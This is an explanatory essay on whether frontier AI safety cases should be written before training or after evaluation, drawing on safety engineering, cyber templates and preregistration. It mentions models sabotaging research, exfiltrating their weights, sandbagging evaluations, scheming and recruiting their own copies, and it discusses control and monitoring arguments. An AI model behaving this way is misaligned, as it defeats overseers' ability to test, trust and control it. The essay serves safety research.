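# Writing AI safety cases before training or after evaluating the trained model

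## What a safety case is and when one can be written

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways, oil platforms and military aircraft have written safety cases for decades, often because regulators require one before operation begins. More recently, researchers, governments and AI companies have taken up the idea for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time.

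The developer of a frontier model knows much less about it before training than an aircraft's designers know before the aircraft is built, because training produces abilities that nobody wrote in by hand. If the developer writes its safety argument before training, it cannot fit the argument to the results, but it may make promises about a model quite unlike the one it gets. Waiting until the trained model has been tested lets the developer base the argument on the model it has, but by then it has spent the money for training and has a strong incentive to find the model safe.

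### The four parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) breaks a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective is the level of safety the system has to reach. The argument explains why the system reaches it, the evidence supports each step of the argument, and the scope sets the conditions under which the case holds.

In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, the safety engineer Tim Kelly (2003) sketches a safety case for a new car braking system. The objective is for the brakes to be acceptably safe in normal operation. The argument has three branches: the engineers have dealt with the hazards, the system complies with the law and the relevant standards, and it improves on older brakes. The evidence would be test results and hazard records. The scope is normal operation, so the case doesn't cover racing.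 Kelly also uses a house brick to show why scope matters, since it is hard to argue that a brick is safe without saying what someone will do with it.

People tend to leave the argument out of safety cases. Kelly reviewed a number of industrial safety cases and found hundreds of pages of failure tables with little explanation of why they showed that the system was safe. Without such an explanation, test results or a list of the developer's good practices are not a safety case. Buhl and colleagues put the burden of proof on the developer, so the system counts as unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. Typically the developer writes the case, somebody else reviews it, and a board or a regulator uses it to decide whether to build or release the system.

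Buhl and colleagues give an example of a safety case for a frontier model, using figures that are only illustrative. The objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause the harm in question, which is called an inability argument. The evidence includes evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, and reports from outside experts who tried to make the model misbehave. The scope covers the model's size and training, its safeguards and who may use it.

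AI companies also publish safety frameworks, which are policies on thresholds, evaluations and safeguards that apply to all of a company's frontier models. A safety case concerns one system, though it can borrow from the framework. According to Buhl and colleagues, the developer must show that it followed the framework and also explain why doing so makes this particular model safe enough.

### What the developer knows at each stage

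During design, the model does not exist yet. The developer is choosing its size, architecture, training data and training compute, and can extrapolate from earlier and smaller models. Every decision is still easy to reverse, including the decision to train at all.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. The developer can monitor the prediction error and test saved copies of the model during the run. It can also stop at any time, though it loses the computation already used. Choices about data are harder to reverse, because excluding a subject before training is fairly simple but removing it after the model has learned it may require training again. Pretraining also produces the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, which someone can steal.

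The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores the model's outputs and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Improvements in ability increasingly come from work done after pretraining, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of an international scientific review. A developer that has tested only the pretrained model has therefore not tested the model it will release. During reinforcement learning, the developer can still pause, go back to a saved copy or change the scoring. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in 2026 while it tightened security, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

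Evaluation gives the developer its first direct evidence about the finished model. The quality of that evidence depends on elicitation, which is testers' effort to draw out the model's full ability. If they make too little effort, a strong model looks weak. By this point the developer has already paid for training, and the remaining inexpensive choices are mostly about who gets access to the model and with what safeguards.

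In internal deployment, a company's own staff use the model, often before any public release. This use can reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing evaluations had missed, which appeared during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. OpenAI then paused access to the model. A company can withdraw access quickly, but this does not undo what the model has already done.

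After release, far more people use the model, and for far more purposes. The company can cut off users who reach the model through its servers, but it cannot recall copies of the weights once it has published them.

Better prompting, further training or new scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) can make a released model more capable than the version the developer evaluated. Buhl and colleagues therefore include a buffer in the scope of the safety case. Their example allows for a year of expected gains from prompting and scaffolding, and for additional training that uses over 10% of the pretraining compute. Once the model's capabilities exceed the buffer, the developer has to prepare a new case.

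### Argument, threshold and evidence plan

In a safety case, a developer can commit separately to a risk threshold, an argument and an evidence plan. Each has its own earliest sensible date, so whether to write it before or after training is a question for each one rather than for the case as a whole.

A risk threshold is the amount of risk the developer will accept. The developer can set it before anyone has designed a model, because the number of deaths a society should tolerate does not depend on the model's architecture. But no evaluation directly measures a probability as small as one in ten million per year, so the developer has to infer it from test results. If the developer fixes the threshold in advance but not the method of inference, it keeps most of its freedom to decide whether the model meets the threshold.

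Companies have mostly used capability thresholds instead, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it needs stronger safeguards. These are easier to test against than a probability of mass death. They are also more likely to become outdated, because each depends on a possibly mistaken judgement about which abilities lead to harm. Buhl and colleagues therefore ask developers to justify their choice of thresholds in the safety case.

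A developer can outline the argument before training. Buhl and colleagues list three kinds of argument: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, effective safeguards are in place, or the model will not use its abilities to cause one. Which kind the developer needs depends on what the trained model can do, so a sensible early version is conditional. If the model stays below a certain level of ability, the developer will argue inability, and if it goes above that level, the developer will have to show that its safeguards hold.

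The second branch may be impossible to complete in advance. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, defines a safety case for a training context as well as a deployment context, so it plainly thinks the idea applies before release. But in 2024 it judged that nobody could write full cases for models significantly more advanced than those available then, because the methods depended on open research questions. It set out to write sketches instead, using assumptions in place of experiments that nobody had run.

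An evidence plan states which tests the developer will run and what results would count for or against safety. The developer has to write it before any results exist, but not necessarily before training starts. A developer could write an honest evidence plan for a fully trained model if nobody had tested it yet. However, developers can test saved copies of a model throughout training, so results may well exist before training ends. The developer would then need to write the plan before those earlier tests.

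A developer can write its safety case both before and after training. For example, it might set its risk threshold a year before training, agree on an outline argument just before the run begins, settle on its tests before looking at any saved copies of the model, and finish the argument after evaluation.

### Timing in safety engineering

Something close to this is now standard advice in older industries, but engineers used to leave the safety case until they had finished designing and analysing the system. Kelly describes the problems this caused for the Alpha Reduction Plant at Sellafield, a British nuclear site. The designers gave a firm proposal to the safety department, which found hazards serious enough to rule out a convincing case. They redesigned the plant at great expense, but the safety department found other serious problems. The designers took the safety case into account from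 the beginning only on the third redesign, which produced a plant they could argue was safe.

Safety cases written late can be weak as well as expensive. Engineers defending an existing design may rely on probability estimates where they could have built in a protective feature, and people forget why they made particular choices. The Military Aviation Authority's *Implementation of improved Air System Safety Case Regulation*, a 2019 notice from the regulator of British military flying, calls the result an "apologetic Safety Case", the best argument anyone can assemble from whatever evidence exists.

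The remedy in Kelly's account, which follows a British defence standard for software, is to issue the case at least three times:

- The preliminary safety case follows the definition of the system's requirements and usually comes before any detailed design. In it the developer sets out the scope, the main hazards, the safety objectives, the intended line of argument and the evidence it expects to produce.
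- The interim safety case follows the initial design and the first checks on it, and takes in what the engineers have learned.
- The operational safety case comes just before the system enters use, with the complete evidence.

A developer can specify a lot at the preliminary stage. *Building a Preliminary Safety Case*, by Kelly, Bate and colleagues, works through the example of a new computer system for controlling aircraft engines. The engineers already had a numerical threshold. Engine failures were allowed to cause the loss of an aircraft about once in 100,000 flight hours, and the control system received a tenth of that allowance, or one failure in a million hours. The outline argument had one branch about the rate of failure and another about correct behaviour. For evidence, the engineers planned simulations, engine trials and an analysis of how components fail. They did not know how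 much computing capacity the finished system would need, and experience had taught them that such predictions often go wrong. They therefore chose a design to which they could add units later, so that the early case did not depend on an accurate prediction.

British military aviation has since moved to four versions of the safety case. Under the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, the official in charge of a purchase first shows that the aircraft has the potential to be managed safely through its life. The second version shows how the project has identified its safety requirements and will substantiate them. The third is a live case for test flying, and the fourth is a live case for service. Planners use gaps in the early versions to decide what evidence the test programme should collect.

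The safety case for test-flying an aircraft is made alongside the case for putting it into service. Much of the evidence about the aircraft does not exist yet, so the test-flight case has to rest on different grounds, which may include specialist crews, tightly controlled conditions and a separate approval process for trials. An AI company is in a similar position when its staff use a model before evaluation is complete, and a safety case for public release would not cover that use.

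Work on a safety case continues after the system enters service. ASEMS Online's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a UK Ministry of Defence procedure, lists ten typical occasions for a new report, from the outline business case to disposal. Staff should also keep trying to refute their own safety case. If counter-evidence undermines it, they may have to gather more evidence, repair the system or take it out of service. Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, found that many engineers struggled to keep their safety cases up to date. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, regard this lifelong process as central to what a safety case is, and criticise most work on AI safety cases for starting too late.

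It is unclear how far the practice carries over to AI. The engineers of the engine controller had a great advantage because their industry already understood the top-level hazards of an aircraft engine. Nobody has a comparable list of hazards for a frontier model. There is also little empirical evidence that safety cases work, as Buhl and colleagues concede, although practitioners mostly believe they do. Engineers have long experience with staged writing, and the alternative has led to some expensive failures. Those are good reasons to start with staged writing, but they don't prove that a preliminary case for a frontier model would be worth much.

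### Risk before release

Cars and toys are tested for safety before sale because they do most of their harm in customers' hands. In January 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that powerful AI does not fit this pattern, because a model could endanger the public while its developer still kept it private. Thieves could take the weights, employees could secretly misuse the model, or the model could pursue goals its developer never intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside machines. This last risk could arise during training. A test just before release does little to prevent theft, and it comes too late to prevent earlier misuse or misbehaviour inside the company.

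METR points out in a footnote that a developer can end the risk from public or internal use of a model by taking it offline, but that stopping a training run does not end the risk of theft, because the developer must guard the weights for as long as it keeps them. On this view, releasing a model through the company's own servers, which is the decision people usually have in mind when they discuss AI safety cases, is one of the easier decisions to reverse.

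Developers must therefore make part of the argument before they evaluate the trained model. Security has to be in place before there is a model to steal, so a developer that needs strong security must make that part of its case before or during training. METR asks developers to forecast a model's abilities before they train it, to avoid building models that their safeguards cannot handle. At a minimum, it asks them to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. It wants these steps in addition to tests before release.

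A thief gains little from a weak model, and a weak model can do little damage inside the company, so how early the safety case has to begin depends on how capable the model will be. The developer knows least about this capability because the model does not exist yet.

### Two worries about the date

Developers might fit the standard to the results. Suppose a company evaluates a new model and finds that it helps with some dangerous task more than anyone expected. The company might conclude that the threshold was too cautious, that the test was unrealistic, or that a different argument for safety was better. It could reach any of these conclusions honestly, and might even be correct, but it would have done so after learning which conclusion would let it release the model.

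The opposite worry is lock-in, or staying bound to an early assumption, threshold or test after it no longer fits the system. For example, a developer may promise to test thoroughly for one danger and then train a model that presents another. Buhl and colleagues warn that highly specific commitments may be a poor fit for more capable systems, because researchers understand those systems poorly and safeguards are changing fast. Governments face a similar problem. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), warns that "acting too early can lead to entrenching ineffective interventions", but also that waiting for firm proof may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

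A developer can guard against lock-in by allowing itself to revise its standard, but this also lets it fit the standard to the results. An outsider can't easily tell whether a company raised a threshold because it was badly set or because the model had crossed it. To judge, the outsider needs at least the earlier version, its date and the company's reasons for the change.

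## Safety case templates for the deployment decision

Most published work on safety cases for frontier models is about whether to deploy a model that the developer has already trained. It includes general frameworks and also templates, which are outline arguments that a developer fills in for its own model. One template, for cyberattacks, is detailed enough to show, claim by claim, how much of it a developer could write before training.

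### A safety case for one decision

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) tie a safety case to the setting where a developer wants to deploy its system, and to a deployment window, a fixed period after which a regulator would have to reassess the system. The developer must also describe everything it plans to deploy, including the monitoring software and the people who review flagged outputs. Clymer and colleagues count internal deployment as deployment. Their framework is for deployment decisions, but they think a developer could adapt it to decide whether to continue training. Buhl and colleagues also take deployment as their main example, and mention the decision to begin a training run as another possible use.

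In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer may accept a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per deployment window, where a catastrophe means something like thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Buhl and colleagues' limit is one in ten million per year, which is 10,000 times stricter if the deployment window lasts a year. Both limits are only illustrations, but the gap between them suggests how much room a developer has if it chooses its limit after seeing the test results.

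Clymer and colleagues sort arguments for safety into four kinds, which they illustrate with reasons a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber might be an infant (inability), be in jail (control), or be someone who doesn't steal (trustworthiness). Alternatively, the head of the security firm might vouch for the diamond's safety (deference, which for AI means relying on a trusted AI adviser). They expect developers to shift from the earlier kinds of argument to the later ones as models become more capable.

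Some of these arguments take much longer to prepare than others. If evaluations show that the inability argument has failed, the developer will probably need a control argument, which depends on monitoring systems, security and staff who can respond quickly. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about work at Anthropic, Bowman (2025) said that no frontier company yet had all the infrastructure for a compelling control argument. A company that starts building this infrastructure only after a worrying test result will have to delay the model's release or release it without the safeguards.

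According to Feakins and colleagues, a later paper also called *Safety Cases* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into components, one of which is a "pretraining safety case". An accompanying article, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues), describes a case that evolves throughout development. Engineers deciding whether to train a model to refuse requests for help with stealing from a bank could consult the current version. After release, a team dealing with a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) could check whether the case had already allowed for it. The article also lists unsolved problems, including how to word the top-level claim and how to measure confidence in an argument. A developer writing a pretraining case now would have to settle these itself.

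### The cyber inability template

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), some of whom worked at AISI, set out how a developer could argue that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it lacks the necessary abilities. They use a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence. An argument either breaks a broad claim into narrower ones or replaces an untestable claim with a similar testable one. Evidence supports the narrowest claims. The notation also includes defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence for it.

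The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues state this claim in words because they don't think anyone can reliably convert test scores into a probability of harm. They then divide cyberattacks into conventional attacks and novel ones, which don't resemble any known attack.

A developer can't test for novel attacks, since it has no list of them. Instead it gives evidence that it will monitor the model and the wider world for new kinds of attack, revise the safety case if it finds one, and take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues record two defeaters: harm might happen faster than the developer can notice and respond, and the developer would have strong incentives not to withdraw a product from the market. A developer that publishes the weights can't withdraw the model later, so it needs more foresight from the start.

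For conventional attacks, the developer begins with risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer can test only the easiest combinations, on the reasoning that a model too weak to help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with sophisticated ones.

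Testing on real infrastructure would be dangerous, so the developer needs proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that require the same skills. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises in which the player searches a computer system for hidden text. One set covers finding weaknesses and another covers exploiting them. To set the pass mark, evaluators estimate how well a technical non-expert and a cybersecurity apprentice, who is one level more skilled, would do on the same tasks with only internet search. Under this risk model, the AI is dangerous if it can raise the non-expert to the apprentice's level.

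The developer can then give people access to the model and see how much better they do on the tasks, or let the model attempt the tasks as an agent, with or without hints from an evaluator. It may need both methods, because an attacker who builds an agent out of the model could get further than one who only asks it questions.

Last, the developer uses the test results to claim that the model stayed below the threshold and that the testers drew out as much of its ability as the risk model requires. If the risk model includes the most skilled attackers, the testers must improve the prompts, tools and fine-tuning (extra training on examples of the task) until more effort brings little gain. A low score could mean that the testers made too little effort or that the model was sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). Fine-tuning gives some protection against both, but it is less reassuring where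 a hostile state might have better training examples than the testers.

### Which claims can come before training

The dates below are inferences from the template, since Goemans and colleagues wrote it for the deployment decision.

| Claim | When the developer can write it | What would reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | The standard before training, the verdict after evaluation | The failure of any claim that supports it |
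| The developer can handle novel attacks | The plans before training, with working monitors before first use | An unfamiliar attack, or harm that spreads faster than staff can respond |
| The chosen risk models are the easiest ones | Before training | A model that fails simple tasks and succeeds at hard ones, or that can attack without human help |
| The proxy tasks and thresholds are a good guide to real attacks | Before training | Evidence that people gain more from the model in practice than its scores suggest |
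| The evaluation setups cover the ways attackers would use the model | In outline before training | New tools that make the model much stronger as an agent |
| Testers drew out enough of the model's ability | The method before training, the finding only with the trained model | A much higher score by someone else, or signs of sandbagging |
| The model stayed below the threshold | Only with the trained model | An error in the evaluation, or a later version with a higher score |

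A developer can draft most of the template before training, and only the last two findings have to wait for the trained model. It could also measure the human baselines early, because the model plays no part in them. Goemans and colleagues say that experiments on people are the ideal way to set the thresholds, but also that they are expensive and hard to do well. A developer that leaves these experiments until the model is ready for release will be tempted to use expert guesses instead.

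Choosing the proxy tasks early also helps guard against one of the template's defeaters, that evaluators might pick tasks on which the model does badly, perhaps because of commercial pressure to deploy. If they choose before the model exists, they can't look for its particular weaknesses. They still know where the developer's previous model was weak, though, and the next one may be weak in the same places. Goemans and colleagues suggest outside validation of the tasks, which would help.

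The claim about the easiest risk models is probably the most vulnerable to unexpected model behavior. It relies on the assumption that anyone who can't do a beginner's work can't do an expert's either, which may not hold for a model. A model could fail some beginners' exercises and still find a weakness that experts had missed, in which case the developer would have drawn a false conclusion from an accurate test result. The claim also assumes a human attacker at every skill level. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template deals with models that assist attackers, and that threats from models acting autonomously need more work.

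A developer can make its early claims less fragile by leaving a margin of safety. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing the model on both the dangerous task and easier versions of it. If the model can manage only a much easier version, the developer knows roughly how far it is from being able to do the dangerous task. A model somewhat more capable than expected would then reduce the margin without overturning the claim. Before training, a developer could decide how large a margin it wants. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists information a developer could disclose before a run, including its planned computing power, a description of its data, and the expected level of capability with an assessment of the risks. With that forecast of capability, a developer could say in advance whether it expects the inability argument to hold.

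Bowman gives a rare account of applying safety cases prepared in advance to a real model. Anthropic had worked for more than two years on safety cases about misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, and had drafted detailed cases for hypothetical future models. Staff planned to argue separately that the model could not cause harm, that it had good intentions and that the company could control it. This plan did not work for Claude Opus 4. It was already doubtful that the model was incapable of simple forms of sabotage, and examining the company's actual security and monitoring changed the team's focus "quite dramatically".

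That is partly an argument against writing safety cases early, but most of the team's recent effort went into learning about Anthropic itself. They talked to hundreds of people to find out who would notice if the model did something strange, whom that person would tell and how quickly anyone would respond. A company could ask many of those questions before training a model. The problems with Anthropic's earlier drafts may have come less from writing them early than from describing a hypothetical company as well as a hypothetical model.

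### Testing a finished model or building a safe one

Feakins and colleagues object to the general approach in the work they review, where a developer calls a model safe because it tested the finished model and found nothing wrong. They argue that aerospace engineers also run tests, but an aircraft is safe because of decisions the engineers made throughout its development, and the absence of a crash during testing would not be enough to call it safe. They want a safety case to cover the choice of architecture, the pretraining data and the later training as well as the final tests.

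Clean test results are weak evidence about rare failures. If testers give a model 10,000 prompts and see no dangerous behaviour, and those prompts are a fair sample of real use, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. (For *n* tests without a failure, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*.) A model that then answers a billion prompts could fail 300,000 times and still be consistent with that result. The test prompts are also unlikely to be a fair sample. Clymer and colleagues point out that users may collectively put more effort into finding jailbreaks than evaluators did.

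This is mainly a problem for arguments about how a model tends to behave, and less so for inability arguments. A model that can't do a task after extensive fine-tuning is unlikely to succeed by luck on the billionth attempt, although better tools might later enable it to do the task.

Part of the complaint concerns the templates' scope, and the researchers largely agree with it. Goemans and colleagues note that developers also need assurance for earlier decisions, such as whether to train a model. AISI called the cyber template a proof of concept and said that a full safety case would also cover the developer's safety culture and staff training. Feakins and colleagues still fault Hilton and colleagues for implying that arguments about organisational culture matter only for less capable systems. A careful organisation seems even more important when a system is capable and nobody fully understands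 it. A developer can make the organisational part of the case before training, because it concerns the company rather than the model.

Feakins and colleagues also found a gap in the cyber template. Goemans and colleagues support the claim about novel attacks directly with evidence about monitoring and emergency plans, but give no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. This gap matters because the plans show only that the developer would react to a new kind of attack. The developer also has to argue that it would react before the attack did serious harm, which the first defeater puts in doubt.

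Engineers can make an aircraft safe by design, but it is less clear that anyone can do this with a frontier model, because training produces abilities that nobody specified. In Feakins and colleagues' own example, the hazard is that a model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The pretraining data includes relevant information, and the dataset is too large for the developer to remove all of it. The developer therefore trains the model on human judgements of its answers. That method is imperfect, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Someone in charge then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. A developer could plan all of these design decisions before training, but it can find out how well they worked only by testing the trained model. Feakins and colleagues also cite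 tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which deliberative alignment reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%.

Safe design is more useful for the systems around the model than for the model itself. Before training, a developer can specify who has access to the weights, which actions a monitor will block and how staff will shut the model down, and can test these measures on an older model. The developer can also show what it removed from the training data. This evidence can support a claim about safeguards, but it only weakly supports a claim about what the new model will be unable to do.

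The objection to a separate pretraining case is that it divides stages of development that affect one another. Suppose a developer removes hacking manuals from its training data and argues, in a pretraining case, that the model will be poor at cyberattacks. During reinforcement learning, the model becomes an excellent programmer and learns to find weaknesses in code. If another team then writes the deployment case from scratch, the developer may never go back and ask why the earlier claim was wrong.

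This could certainly happen, but the cause would be the lost connection between the documents. Having two documents is harder to avoid, because the decision to train comes well before the decision to deploy and involves different dangers, such as theft of the weights during the run. Somebody has to be able to read an argument when the decision to train is made. The developer can have a pretraining case without breaking up the argument if it carries the same claims forward from one version to the next, as engineers do in the staged cases of older industries.

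### Doubts about writing safety cases at all

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, would prefer companies to publish risk reports rather than safety cases. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), he argues that researchers who have to explain why a model is safe will start to reason towards that conclusion, and that the pressure to do so is greater if the company would go ahead anyway and wants to look good. A risk report would collect the important evidence for and against danger, including security incidents, misbehaviour by models and promises the company had broken, but would not have to reach a verdict on the level of risk.

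The objection is strongest against a safety case that a developer writes after evaluation. A developer that writes earlier can commit to an evidence plan before it knows the results, though it still isn't neutral. Risk reports have a different timing advantage. A reader of Greenblatt's essay commented that companies will probably tie safety cases to new releases but can issue a risk report at any time.

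One reply is that the developer should bear the burden of proof. A company that only has to report evidence can avoid looking for bad news, and a lack of evidence of danger may then be mistaken for safety. Greenblatt agrees about the burden of proof, but expects that companies would respond by writing bad safety cases, which would not alarm people enough to make anyone act. He would accept a safety case as one part of a risk report, alongside criticism. Feakins and colleagues answer that a safety case is supposed to involve gathering evidence of risk throughout development, so Greenblatt's complaint is about badly done safety cases.

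Joshua Clymer has found the exercise useful. In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a survey of expert opinion, he describes a problem he noticed by thinking about what a complete safety case would need. A model might turn against people so rarely that testing misses it, and then persuade its other copies to do the same. He concluded that developers may need to run a mixture of models that don't share faults. A developer would want to know this before spending its whole budget on training one model. But for now, Clymer agrees with Greenblatt that policy should favour risk reports, because safety cases take more work and would restrict development more.

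To counter one-sided reasoning, Clymer and colleagues also propose that outside experts write a risk case, arguing that the system is dangerous, and that evaluators consider it alongside the safety case before deciding. Feakins and colleagues reply that the UK Ministry of Defence, among others, looked at risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Those rejections are a reason for caution, but they are weaker evidence against using the two together than against using risk cases alone.

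Greenblatt also doubts that companies could write strong enough cases in time. If they build AI that outperforms top human experts within four years, he gives them less than a 20% chance of producing high-assurance cases, meaning thorough arguments that the risk to humanity's survival is very low. They would need security that could withstand the most capable states, and they would have to show that the model was not scheming. He doesn't expect a company that can't do this to stop voluntarily. Clymer doesn't expect high assurance about dramatically superhuman AI for at least five years, though he thinks a few years of careful research could justify more than 90% confidence.

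If Greenblatt is right, enforcing a rule that developers must finish a high-assurance safety case before training would stop the most advanced projects. If governments didn't enforce the rule, developers would write many weak cases. A more modest early case, in which the developer marks the parts it can't yet complete, would still be useful. A developer that can't sketch how it would fill those gaps would find this out before it has paid for the training run.

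Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, doubts that safety engineering is the right example to follow. Engineers who work on aircraft or reactors manage a huge number of parts, most of which they understand. An AI system has fairly few parts, and the most important one is a model that nobody understands well. The risks that companies want to address with AI safety cases also involve an adversary, which may be a person misusing the model or the model itself. Feakins and colleagues make the related point that safety cases and security cases have historically belonged to separate fields. In the survey, Shlegeris adds that researchers spend too much time on scenarios in which companies and governments are willing to accept very costly safety measures.

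Unlike metal fatigue, an adversary can react to a safety case. The claim that nobody can get round a filter may be true at release and false a month later. Claims about attackers therefore go out of date faster than most, and a developer that writes them before training should expect to rewrite them. Publishing a test plan early could also help the adversary, for instance if the plan ended up in the model's training data. Shlegeris later accepted that a developer could in theory write a case that did not treat the AI as an adversary. One person who replied to him thought that AI lacked strong safety cases because researchers still had more to learn, and that this was no reason to give up the comparison with engineering.

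### Dynamic safety cases

A developer that makes claims early needs a way to notice when they stop being true. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes linking measurable indicators to the claims in a safety case, so that a change in an indicator triggers a revision.

The cyber template, for example, includes the claim that testers drew out enough of the model's ability. Goemans and colleagues already suggest that evaluators watch public leaderboards for better prompts and tools. The developer could make this an indicator by recording the best score anyone has achieved with a similar model. If that score rose too far above the developer's own, the developer would reopen the claim about elicitation, then the test result that depends on it, and then the conclusion about cyber risk. For novel attacks, the indicator might be the time staff take to shut the model down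 in a drill.

Other proposals contain parts of this idea. Goemans and colleagues include a revision protocol that explains how the developer will update the case if circumstances change. Buhl and colleagues' capability buffer has a similar purpose. Clymer and colleagues want outside auditors to keep checking whether a case still holds, and to withdraw approval at once if it doesn't. Indicators would make it easier to tell which claim had failed.

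Safety case templates could also be useful during training. Before the run, a developer could forecast the model's scores at several points and note which claims depend on each forecast. If a saved copy then scored far above the forecast, the developer would have to reconsider its risk models and safeguards while there was still time to pause the run. The recorded scores would also help an outsider tell a correction from a convenient change of standard, if the developer had decided in advance which scores would count as too high.

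Indicators don't help with dangers that nobody has written a claim about, and a model that sandbags will keep indicator readings low. A developer can also revise its safety case and carry on as before. Goemans and colleagues' warning about the incentives against withdrawing a model applies here too, because withdrawal is just as expensive after an indicator changes.

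## Preregistration in medicine, psychology and AI testing

Scientists also have to distinguish honest corrections from convenient ones. A researcher who measures ten things and reports only the one that worked can publish an effect that doesn't exist. The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers record their hypothesis, method and success criterion, with a timestamp, before the data exist. Medical researchers have done this for more than twenty years and psychologists for more than ten. Their mixed experience is a fair guide to what an AI developer would gain by committing early to an evidence plan.

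### How a late choice produces a pass

Suppose a model is over a danger threshold, and its developer has five test setups with different prompts and tools. Each setup has a 20% chance of missing the danger and passing the model. If the developer names one setup in advance, the chance of a false pass is 20%. If it runs all five and reports the most reassuring result, it gets a false pass unless every setup catches the danger. If the setups err independently, the chance of a false pass is then 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%.

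A pass chosen in this way is much weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a reader initially thinks the model is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and that a safe model passes any one setup 95% of the time. After a pass on a setup named in advance, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 50% to about 17%. After a pass on the best of five setups, it falls only to about 40%. A reader who doesn't know about the other four setups will still put the chance at about 17%.

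This can happen without bad faith. A team might get an alarming score, notice a real flaw in the setup, fix it and try again, stopping when the model passes. Each step looks like ordinary debugging, but if the team would try up to five setups, the chance of a false pass is still 67%. Choosing the threshold after seeing the score is worse, because the developer can then pass any model.

Real setups are seldom independent, since they share tasks, staff and blind spots. If all five always erred together, the chance of a false pass would stay at 20%. If they shared a single result half the time and erred independently the other half, the chance would be about 44%. Dependence can also raise the chance. If no two setups ever erred together, the five chances of 20% would add up to 100%, and one setup would always give a false pass.

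Shared blind spots limit cherry-picking, but they also weaken honest testing. Suppose a developer treats the model as dangerous if any one of the five setups detects the danger. It would miss the danger only about 0.03% of the time if the setups were independent, but 20% of the time if they all erred together. With independent setups, this strict rule would also flag a safe model as dangerous 23% of the time. A developer that picks its rule in advance has to weigh false passes against false alarms before it knows which would suit it.

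### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. None of the earlier trials had registered its outcomes before publication, whereas all of the later ones had done so in the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov.

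Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If the investigators had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, between 12 and 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, which is very close to the old rate.

This is a before-and-after comparison, and Kaplan and Irvin make no causal claim from it. Anything else that changed around 2000 could explain part of the drop. They found that investigators compared treatments with placebos about as often in both periods, so a shift to tougher comparison treatments is an unlikely cause. They could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, which would leave less room for a new treatment to help. The institute had also taken a more direct part in designing trials, and reporting standards had become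 stricter in other ways.

Eighteen of the 25 later trials on their list received their first funding before 2000, the year the registry opened, which is a further reason for caution. Many were probably under way before they registered, though they could still have registered before anyone saw the results. If registration did help, it may have helped even when it came partway through a trial. An AI developer that has already begun training might likewise still benefit from writing a safety case before it evaluates the model.

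### Registered reports and ordinary preregistration

Psychologists have tried a stronger form of commitment called a registered report, in which a journal reviews the study plan and decides whether to publish before the results exist. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. They found that 96% of the ordinary papers reported support for that hypothesis, compared with 44% of the registered reports.

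The gap is large, but this comparison is confounded too. Registered reports remove two sources of bias at once, because authors can't adjust the analysis to get a positive result and journals can't reject the paper for a negative one. The two groups of papers may also differ in topic and in the kind of researcher who wrote them.

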